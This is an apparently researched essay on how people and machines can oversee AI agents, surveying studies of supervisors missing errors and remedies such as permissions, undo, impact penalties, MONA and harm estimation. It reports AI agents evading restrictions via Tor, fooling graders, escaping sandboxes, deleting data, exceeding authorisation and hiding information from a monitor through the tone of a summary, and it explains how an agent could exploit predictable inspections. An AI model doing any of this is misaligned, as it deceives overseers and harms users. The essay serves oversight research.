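According to one argument, an overseer loses control of a better planner because it cannot foresee the planner's moves and so cannot prepare enough responses. The argument relies on the premise that a regulator needs a response for every disturbance.

Both steps leading to the conclusion are too strong. A feedback loop responds to what has already happened, so it can work without foresight if the overseer notices the problem in time and the damage is still reversible. And the regulator needs a separate response for every disturbance unless one response can bring several of them to the same outcome. An overseer who has to keep three things within limits, such as the bank balance, the list of people the agent may contact and the amount of data leaving the building, may be able to do so without following most of what the agent does.

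Ashby calculated that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to only one man-power, a figure that leaves out what subordinates contribute. Overseers can also use machines. Telukunta and colleagues argue that for oversight to be effective, the variety that people can handle, multiplied by the amplification that machines provide, must be at least the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak. If a team can judge 50 cases a day and its agents produce 10,000 actions a day that need judging, machines have to settle all but one in 200. The requirement rises with every agent the firm adds, and Telukunta and colleagues warn that the better a company gets at deploying agents automatically, the more easily its agents exceed what it can oversee.

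The machines that do this monitoring are also part of the system, so their own goals and errors matter. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies of the same model and have the same blind spots.

An agent is a harder problem than a blizzard because it can plan around its overseer. In Ashby's game, a perfect regulator wins even if the opponent picks the worst possible row every time, because the regulator sees each choice before it responds and has an answer in the table. But an agent can defeat the regulator in ways the game doesn't allow. It can hide its move, do something that isn't in the table, act before the regulator can respond, or disable the response.

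Suppose an overseer inspects every tenth payment. If errors fall at random on 100 of an agent's payments, the chance that the inspections miss all of them is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. An agent that has worked out the pattern can make all 100 wrong payments where the overseer doesn't inspect, so the inspections are certain to miss them. Picking payments at random would remove the pattern, provided the agent cannot learn which ones the overseer has picked.

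Timing gives a planner a similar advantage. If reviews are daily and a deviation doubles every 6 hours, a deviation that begins at a random time grows about 5.4-fold on average before the next review. One that an agent starts just after a review grows 16-fold. Chin and colleagues give a military example of exploiting such limits, in which an army is large enough but the enemy moves faster than its troops can regroup.

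The 2026 incidents include some of this behaviour. For example, the AISI agent rewrote its posts, and the OpenAI agents tried to fool a grader. But evasion can also produce evidence. The AISI agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project it was attacking, and the Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm. The agent had planned around one overseer but was caught by another that it apparently hadn't considered. AISI also found no attempt by the agents to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, so they were not doing everything they could to escape control.

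A gap in planning ability therefore leads to loss of control when the agent can manipulate the feedback loop or do irreversible harm before the loop can respond. However well the agent plans, the office manager can detect an unauthorised payment from a statement sent directly by the bank, as long as the agent cannot alter the statement. If the manager relies on the agent's own summary, the agent controls the measurement, and the money may stay missing even if the manager responds perfectly to the summary.

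## How much overseers catch in practice

In tests so far, people and AI models supervising agents have let through or failed to fix a large share of the agents' mistakes. Nearly all of these tests measure whether an overseer notices an error. Hardly anyone has measured how well overseers anticipate effects that have not happened yet, which is a different skill.

If the invoice agent has cancelled the disputed bill, the office manager can notice this by comparing the books with last week's copy. If the agent is about to send the customer a reminder, the manager has to predict how the customer will react, because the books don't show it. A refund for the wrong amount falls between these cases. An overseer can stop it before it goes out without predicting anything, because the facts that make it wrong are already on file.

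### People who approve an agent's actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action themselves, and a second left this to an AI reviewer. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

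The rules gave the weakest protection. The 35 people who set them faced 245 overreaching actions in total, and 148 (60%) went ahead. People who approved every action blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies they still let through about 40%. The AI reviewer let through about 46%.

The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. They saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, but the rules didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

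The participants judged whether pending actions matched a request, and didn't have to forecast what those actions would lead to. The day was also scripted, the researcher had assigned the tasks, and no real money or data was at risk, so people might guard their own inboxes more carefully.

People also miss errors when they can read a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first, people supervised several tasks at once. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine attempts, listing a website's tuna appetisers in five of ten, and comparing the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets in ten of twelve. One participant believed a log that listed three items in the cart when there were two.

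For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. All of these studies measured whether people noticed errors that were already present.

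### AI supervisors during a run

People can't read every step of thousands of agent runs, so researchers have tested whether AI models can supervise instead. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used small AI models as back-office agents for a simulated online shop, doing tasks such as working out refunds for late deliveries. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model saw the run so far and the action the agent proposed. It could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisor wasn't told which were which.

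To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the replacement action and let the agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The score is

success rate with the intervention − success rate without it − 5 points

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the intervention and one of five without it, the supervisor scores 80 − 20 − 5 = 55 points. A supervisor that breaks a good run loses points by the same formula, and one that never intervenes scores zero.

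| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 | 18.1 |

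The supervisors interrupted almost every failing run, but this raised the agents' success rate less than half as much as a perfect fix would have. They were much better at noticing problems than at choosing when to intervene and what correction to make.

GPT-6.1 Sol's single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed and could read the whole record, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised the run live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap, so Sol may be an exception. Its result is still a reason not to choose a supervisor only for its skill at explaining past failures.

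These scores are hard to apply elsewhere, mainly because 71% of the test runs were heading for failure. Suppose only 2% were, and that interrupting a good run lost the 5 points but did no other harm. At the same rates of intervention and repair, Gemini 3.8 Flash's net score would fall to about 0.4 and GPT-6 Luna's to about −1. Luna would interrupt roughly 16 good runs for every bad one. Another problem is that one small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

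The supervisors had to judge before a run ended whether it was going wrong, which takes some anticipation. But the facts they needed were in the shop's records, such as a memo the agent hadn't opened. No customer answered an email, so the test could not measure whether supervisors foresaw how people would react.

### Failures that a good result hides

Many overseers check only the result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long experiment, and deleting it destroyed weeks of computation. The benchmark still scored the run as a success because the project built correctly.

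Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, work at a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. A separate audit found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. The agent had acknowledged a risk in only 3% of the 65 cases, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. Failures were also hard to see from the end of a run, because the last step looked correct by itself in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs.

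Six leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 then tried to find the first mistake in a selection of the runs. The best identified the exact step in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed terminal runs, though one model reached 63% on the much shorter biology runs. The models often came close. When Rahman and colleagues accepted answers within three steps of the mistake, GPT-5.5's score on software runs rose from 22% to 49%.

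They call it far easier to tell whether a run failed at all, but their own figures give little support for this outside biology. They combine precision P, the share of flagged runs that had really failed, and recall R, the share of failed runs that the model flagged, into the standard score

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Of the 600 software runs, 306 had failed. A judge that flagged every run as a failure would have a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 68%. Only GPT-5.5 beat this, with 70%. It flagged 82% of the failed runs, but also about 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the good runs but caught only 32% of the failures. On the terminal runs, the best model had an F1 score of 88%, but three-quarters of those runs had failed, so flagging everything would have scored 86%.

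Noticing a mistake also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. After a first mistake, terminal agents usually noticed the error but solved only 19% of the tasks. Software agents overlooked the error in 76% of runs but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the problem. Rahman and colleagues treat these recovery figures as rough indications of direction because the samples are smaller.

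Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes, outperformed the much larger judges. When Scout picked the best of several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%. This method works when an overseer can discard the other attempts. It doesn't work for an agent that pays invoices, because every attempt would send real money.

The study measures only whether overseers notice mistakes when they can read the finished run. Its main weakness is that it relies on the idea of a single first mistake, but about 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no clear turning point.

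### Finding the decisions a person should check

A manager with ten minutes can't read a long record of an agent's work, but could check three decisions if something picked out the right three. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight AI models pick out the decisions to check, using three sets of 100 software examples.

One set came from real conversations in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. The models saw the record only up to the objection and had to identify the decision the agent should have asked the user to confirm. They cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the conversations, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues reorganised the record by linking each request to the actions and responses that followed, which raised the best result to 61%. Without this help, the average for three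 of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of the records to 42% on the longest third.

In another set, the researchers changed five behaviours in each program so that they no longer matched its documentation, but all the existing tests still passed. Without help, the models scored between 0.17 and 0.51 out of 1 for locating the changed code. For the last set, the researchers deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the models had to identify the choices that the deletions left open. Their scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.49.

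The conversations test anticipation more closely than the other two sets do, because a model had to recognise why a decision would matter to a user who had not yet complained. But the decision was already in the record, so the models had to notice it and judge its importance, not forecast its effects. The main results also don't measure how often a model would bother people needlessly, because each of the 100 conversations contained something worth flagging.

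### Whether supervising wears people down

A single test can't show how well an overseer will perform six months later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseers get worse with time, for two reasons. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the second problem an irony of automation, because the operator has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle but has lost the practice needed to do so.

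The paper adds that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired overseer's quick approvals will reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim. The overseer then has even less reason to read closely.

The paper argues against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It says that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This argument is plausible, but the paper reports no new measurements, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from developers' accounts of their own work. The participants in Yan's study approved many overreaching actions within one simulated day, which suggests that long-term wear on overseers is not the only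 problem.

Employers could measure any decline directly by planting known errors in an agent's work, as the paper suggests. If a manager caught 18 of 20 planted errors in January and 11 of 20 in June, the employer would have good reason to arrange a rest or retraining.

Fatigue affects only some of what oversight requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for effective oversight. The relevant information has to reach the overseers in time, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is still possible and would address the risk. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

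The framework's conditions help identify why oversight failed. People in Yan's study saw a description of each action they approved and could have blocked it, so they probably misunderstood what they saw or were unwilling to block it. A clearer log would not have helped them much. The framework is based on expert discussion and does not measure how well oversight works. When Gaube and colleagues applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They also warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact.

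### Predicting an agent's next actions

No published study seems to have had people watch a language-model agent at work and predict its next actions or their effects. In the closest experiment, from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three example runs of a simple scripted character on a grid and the first 19 moves of another run, then predicted the next five. A character that follows a fixed script should be much easier to predict than an agent that rewrites its plan after each result, so even perfect scores on the grid would be weak evidence that people could predict the invoice agent's forty steps.

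Research on oversight is sparse more generally. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys work on agents that carry out long tasks. Of the 1,419 relevant papers found in its first search, only ten were mainly about why such agents fail, how reliable they are or how to oversee them. That count depends partly on the search terms, and a second search aimed largely at these topics found more.

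Testing predictions of actions would not be difficult. Researchers could pause runs at random and ask overseers for the probability of each likely next step. A standard way to score such a forecast is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An overseer who is 90% sure that the agent will email the customer scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

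Predictions of effects would take longer to test, because researchers would have to wait to see whether the customer pays, complains or leaves. They would also need to know what the customer would have done without the email. Canale and Soulis could answer that kind of question by rewinding their simulated shop, which isn't possible with real customers. Researchers could instead send reminders to a random half of similar customers and compare the two groups, but this would show only the average effect of a reminder, not its effect on any one customer.

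## Limiting effects that cannot be predicted

An overseer who cannot foresee the effects of an agent's actions can still limit the damage. An agent with no payment account cannot pay the wrong person, whatever it plans, so removing the account prevents that mistake even if nobody predicted it. Other remedies depend on a person or program estimating effects in advance, and they fail when the estimate is wrong.

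| Remedy | What someone has to forecast |
|---|---|
| Removing permissions | Nothing about particular actions |
| Favouring actions that can be undone | Whether a given action can be undone |
| Penalising large changes | How an action alters what the agent could achieve later |
| Rewarding only approved steps | Whether a step will prove useful |
| Estimating harm before each action | How likely and how serious the harm is |
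| Proving that a system is safe | Every effect that matters to the proof |
| Not building the agent | Which designs would be too dangerous |

### Narrow permissions

Under the computer security rule of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read the bank account but not to pay from it. The overseer writes a list of permitted tools and uses, and ordinary software blocks everything else.

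Limits on an agent's access have to be enforced from outside the model, because agents are poor at limiting themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents on tasks that a tool with little access could handle, but where a more powerful tool was also available. Agents often chose the more powerful tool, especially after the weaker one had failed temporarily. Telling them to prefer less access helped only a little after such failures, though extra training helped substantially. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), most work on least privilege for agents now enforces it outside the model. Progent, for example, applies written policies to tool calls, and AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step.

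Permissions are usually too coarse to stop an agent from misusing a tool that it needs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed or sent something that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Half of these runs affected people outside the workspace. Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. For example, if two emails matched the description of the one to forward, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. On ambiguous tasks like this, the models acted without asking 39% of the time. Even on the unambiguous tasks, 4% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. A rule that lets the agent send email would have permitted many of these actions.

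Permissions can also combine. If one agent can read customer records and another can write to outsiders, the two together can leak the records, although neither could do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before deploying the agents. A firm with 20 agents has 190 pairs to check, and more combinations if it also considers groups of three.

The main drawbacks of a limit are that the agent can do less and that someone has to enforce the limit correctly. Anthropic's exercises were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown weaknesses.

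### Actions that can be undone

An overseer can let an agent act freely where mistakes are reversible and require approval elsewhere. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency. According to TechInformed, the agencies want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records.

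It is harder than it sounds to tell which actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message, for example, is not a true undo if an outsider has already read it.

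Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. Of the 203 tools that were not read-only, they placed 115 in the least reversible class. They drafted these labels with the help of AI. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it. Deciding that an action is reversible therefore requires a forecast, although a much simpler one than predicting everything the action will cause.

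Their approval rule did not reduce interruptions. In records of 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. It did better on attacks that use hidden text meant to hijack the agent. It stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while the simple rule stopped 18. The 11 that the simple rule missed all involved web visits, which their rule treated as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read. They did not rerun the agents, so the study can't show how people would have answered the approval requests or what the agents would have tried next.

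Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, an agent created a database table and a colleague later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the colleague's work. Restoring a saved copy of a file caused the same problem. A more careful method merged the two sets of changes, but it had to stop and defer when both had altered the same passage.

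Few researchers have built ways to undo what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and mechanisms that reverse effects outside the agent's own system were even rarer. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, saves the system's state before every destructive action. However, it cannot recall an email, and it relies on human approval for irreversible actions outside its own system.

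### Penalties for large changes

Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to build caution into the objectives of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. The researchers subtracted reward for any large change to an agent's surroundings instead of listing everything the agent must not break.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a version called attainable utility preservation. The designer adds a set of auxiliary goals that the agent does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal. Let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change that it makes to these attainable scores:

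PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task, SCALE is the sum of the attainable scores after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the invoice agent can either cancel the disputed bill, which balances the books at once, or flag it for the manager. It has two auxiliary goals, collecting debts and keeping complete records. With invented numbers and λ at 0.5, the calculation is:

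| | Do nothing | Cancel the bill | Flag the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Attainable score for collecting debts | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Attainable score for complete records | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 1 |
| Reward minus scaled penalty | 0 | 1 − 0.5 × 12/20 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.775 |

The penalty makes the agent flag the bill instead of cancelling it. If λ is below about 0.36, though, cancelling still scores higher.

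The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in small grid worlds as few as five were enough to make the agent behave cautiously. Breaking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, including ones nobody has specified. The full method passed all five of their tests, including not trapping a crate in a corner and not disabling an off-switch. It penalises increases in attainable scores as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal.

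A slightly earlier method, relative reachability, looks at situations instead of goals. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty as

(1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)

where N is the number of possible states of the world, c is the current state, b is a baseline state for comparison, and R(b, x) measures how easily the agent could get from b to state x. If an action puts 20 of 100 states out of reach that would otherwise have been easy to reach, the penalty is 0.2. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, which was not true of older methods that asked only whether the agent could return to where it started.

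The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to prevent any change, even one it didn't cause. In one test world, such an agent would take a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed. The final methods in both papers compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Relative reachability failed two of Turner and colleagues' five tests with its original baseline and decrease-only penalty, but they expected it to pass all five with their design choices.

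Attainable utility preservation and relative reachability both need forecasts, which can miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the simple version of attainable utility preservation looked only one step ahead. If the agent waited one step, it could still disable the switch afterwards, so disabling it immediately seemed to change little. The penalty was 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being shut down. Simulating several more steps fixed this, but that requires a good model of the world. Relative reachability is also hard to use beyond small worlds because it compares every pair of states, and a set of account books with 300 yes-or-no entries has about 10^90 states. Turner and colleagues expected their own method, attainable utility preservation, to scale better because it needs attainable scores only for the auxiliary goals.

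Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents. They replaced the attainable scores with ratings from a panel of weaker AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its ratings and those of a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The caution setting adjusts itself after each outcome:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

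The loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 after a good one, α is the rate of bad outcomes that the overseer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 5%, one bad outcome raises λ by as much as 19 good ones lower it. If the fallback is always safe, the average rate of bad outcomes settles at or below α over a long enough run, even if the tasks change.

In a test on 300 software repairs, the strongest candidate repair came from an agent that had secret instructions to plant a flaw about half the time. Without the penalty, 55% of the accepted repairs contained a flaw and 29% fixed the problem. With a 5% target, 5.0% contained a flaw, but only 14.3% fixed the problem, barely more than the 12% fixed by always choosing the fallback. But in a text-based adventure game, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward.

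The method does not require a forecast of the overall rate of harm, because it learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati therefore say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Raising λ after the harm does not help if even one bad outcome is too many.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

A different approach is to change what an agent learns to plan for. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that come later. This is how agents learn long strategies, including ones that deceive whoever is scoring them. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, breaks the link. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step:

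immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful a step will be. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why those benefits would follow.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes a program to pass them. If the tests are thorough, it earns a reward of 0.9 for the tests but only 0.6 for the program, because the tests are hard to pass. If the tests are trivial, it earns 0.8 for the tests and 1 for the program. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors trivial tests by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step on that step's reward alone, so it favors thorough tests by 0.9 to 0.8.

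Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower but its programs were better, even though both versions received the same rewards at each step.

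In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The experiment used data built so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

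The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, monitored by a camera. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA never did.

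These results depend on the basis for approval. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The smuggling returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Approving steps because they worked restores the incentive that MONA removes, so the overseer has to rely on a forecast even when better information is available.

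The approval in the first two experiments was narrow and imperfect, but in the camera world it came from a policy already known to be correct. When Heath replaced that policy with a predictor learned from examples, the best run still showed no cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, while the original experiment used around a million, so longer training might close much of the gap.

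MONA limits what an agent has reason to aim for, but it is less effective against unintended effects. If the overseer fails to foresee that a payment reminder will drive a customer away, the agent will still earn approval for sending it. MONA also offers no protection against a single harmful step, so each step must be too small to do serious damage, which is hard to ensure when one tool call can make a file public. And it would rule out some excellent strategies. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a mistake, and an overseer who shared their view would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor adequately.

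### Estimating harm before acting

The overseer's forecast could instead come from a machine that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a Scientist AI. It would try to explain the world and answer questions about it, without acting. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate is too high.

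The predictor must not become an agent itself, or it might skew its answers to bring about some result. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving it a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They also suggest asking it only hypothetical questions, so that its answers are less likely to influence what they describe. The disinterested predictor described earlier has a similar design.

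Small risks still add up over a run. If the guardrail allows 40 steps that each have just under a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 33% if the risks are independent. A stricter threshold reduces this but blocks more harmless work. The predictor also has the same limits on foresight as any planner. If it can predict only that 3% of customers leave after a reminder, it will give every reminder the same score, and the threshold will allow all of them or none.

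A predictor might still have helped in the summer of 2026, even though nobody could have predicted which company's scanner would run Claude Mythos 5's harmful package. It only needed to give a reasonable probability that the internet connection was real, and to recognise that publishing the package would be an attack if it was. The model had reached the second conclusion itself before dismissing it.

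Estimates of harm can also decide how closely to check each action. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action it estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the harm c, from 0 to 1, that would follow. It then picks the response with the lowest total of remaining harm and cost:

(share of errors that get through) × p × c + cost of the response

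These are the values in their simulation, with the costs on the same scale as harm:

| Response | Share of errors that get through | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the action directly | 100% | 0 |
| Verify it automatically | 42% | 0.02 |
| Try it in a sandbox | 15% | 0.03 |
| Ask a person | 4% | 0.05 |

A system that considered only the agent's uncertainty would treat three actions alike if each had a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the harm from an error, c, differed widely. A web search with c at 0.05 has an expected harm of 0.01, which is less than the burden of any check, so it runs directly. An edit that can be undone, with c at 0.4, has an expected harm of 0.08, and using a sandbox lowers the total, including the burden of the check, to about 0.04. A bank transfer with c at 0.9 has an expected harm of 0.18. It can't run in a sandbox, but asking a person lowers the total to about 0.06.

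Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 sets of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions per run. Without checks, 32.8% of runs included a seriously harmful error. Ranking actions by uncertainty alone cut this to 14.8%, and CASEL cut it to 7.0% with the same amount of computing. A simpler rule that ranked actions by p × c had a slightly lower rate, 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

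Most of CASEL's advantage came from treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. When it could respond only with automatic verification, the rate of harmful runs rose back to 15.5%. Giving each run a fixed budget of risk also raised the rate, to 11.8%, because once a run had used up its budget, its later checks went to trivial actions.

The simulation compares these rules under a set of assumptions and gives little evidence of how well any of them would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues chose the error rates and the effectiveness of each check, and they tested no real agent. When CASEL underestimated every harm by half, 18.8% of runs included a serious harm. An overseer would find this kind of error hard to notice, because an effect that nobody imagined adds nothing to c.

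### Proofs of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) groups together several research programmes that aim for a quantitative guarantee of safety rather than just an estimate. Each has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result might be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

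Undecidability does not rule out this approach, because developers can decline to run any system for which they have no proof.

The more serious objection is that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million according to the model, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The real chance of harm could then be as high as

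0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change the total. Anthropic's July incidents are an example of such an omission. A proof that its agents could not harm outsiders would probably have depended on the false premise that the exercises had no internet connection.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, though it needn't be complete, and where possible it should assume too many possible outcomes rather than too few. A cautious model of a customer might treat any reply to an email as possible. The proof would then hold however the customer reacted, but the verifier could approve very few emails, because almost every email has some possible reply that leads to trouble.

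Guarantees are therefore most promising where people already understand the agent's surroundings well. A developer could plausibly prove that an agent never pays more than £500 to an account outside an approved list, because the proof would mainly have to model the payment software. Such a proof would work much like a permission limit, with more assurance that the limit has no gaps. Proving that the agent never misleads a customer would be harder, because it would require a model of what customers believe.

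### Not building long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also propose strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, which choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period.

They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, since people might otherwise interfere with its plan. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent capable enough to recognise a test has reason to behave well until it is over. The rule of three, which sets an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of runs without a failure, is valid only if an agent behaves in use as it did in the test. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a page from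 CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes such agents as systems "that cannot be safely tested".

The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support but also complicate it. OpenAI's agents used deception to pursue a goal when they spent days trying to fool a grader. But the AI Security Institute found no attempt by its agents to break out of their test environment, and its more capable models did not consistently cheat more. Tests also revealed a good deal of bad behaviour, though they would miss an agent skilled enough to hide it.

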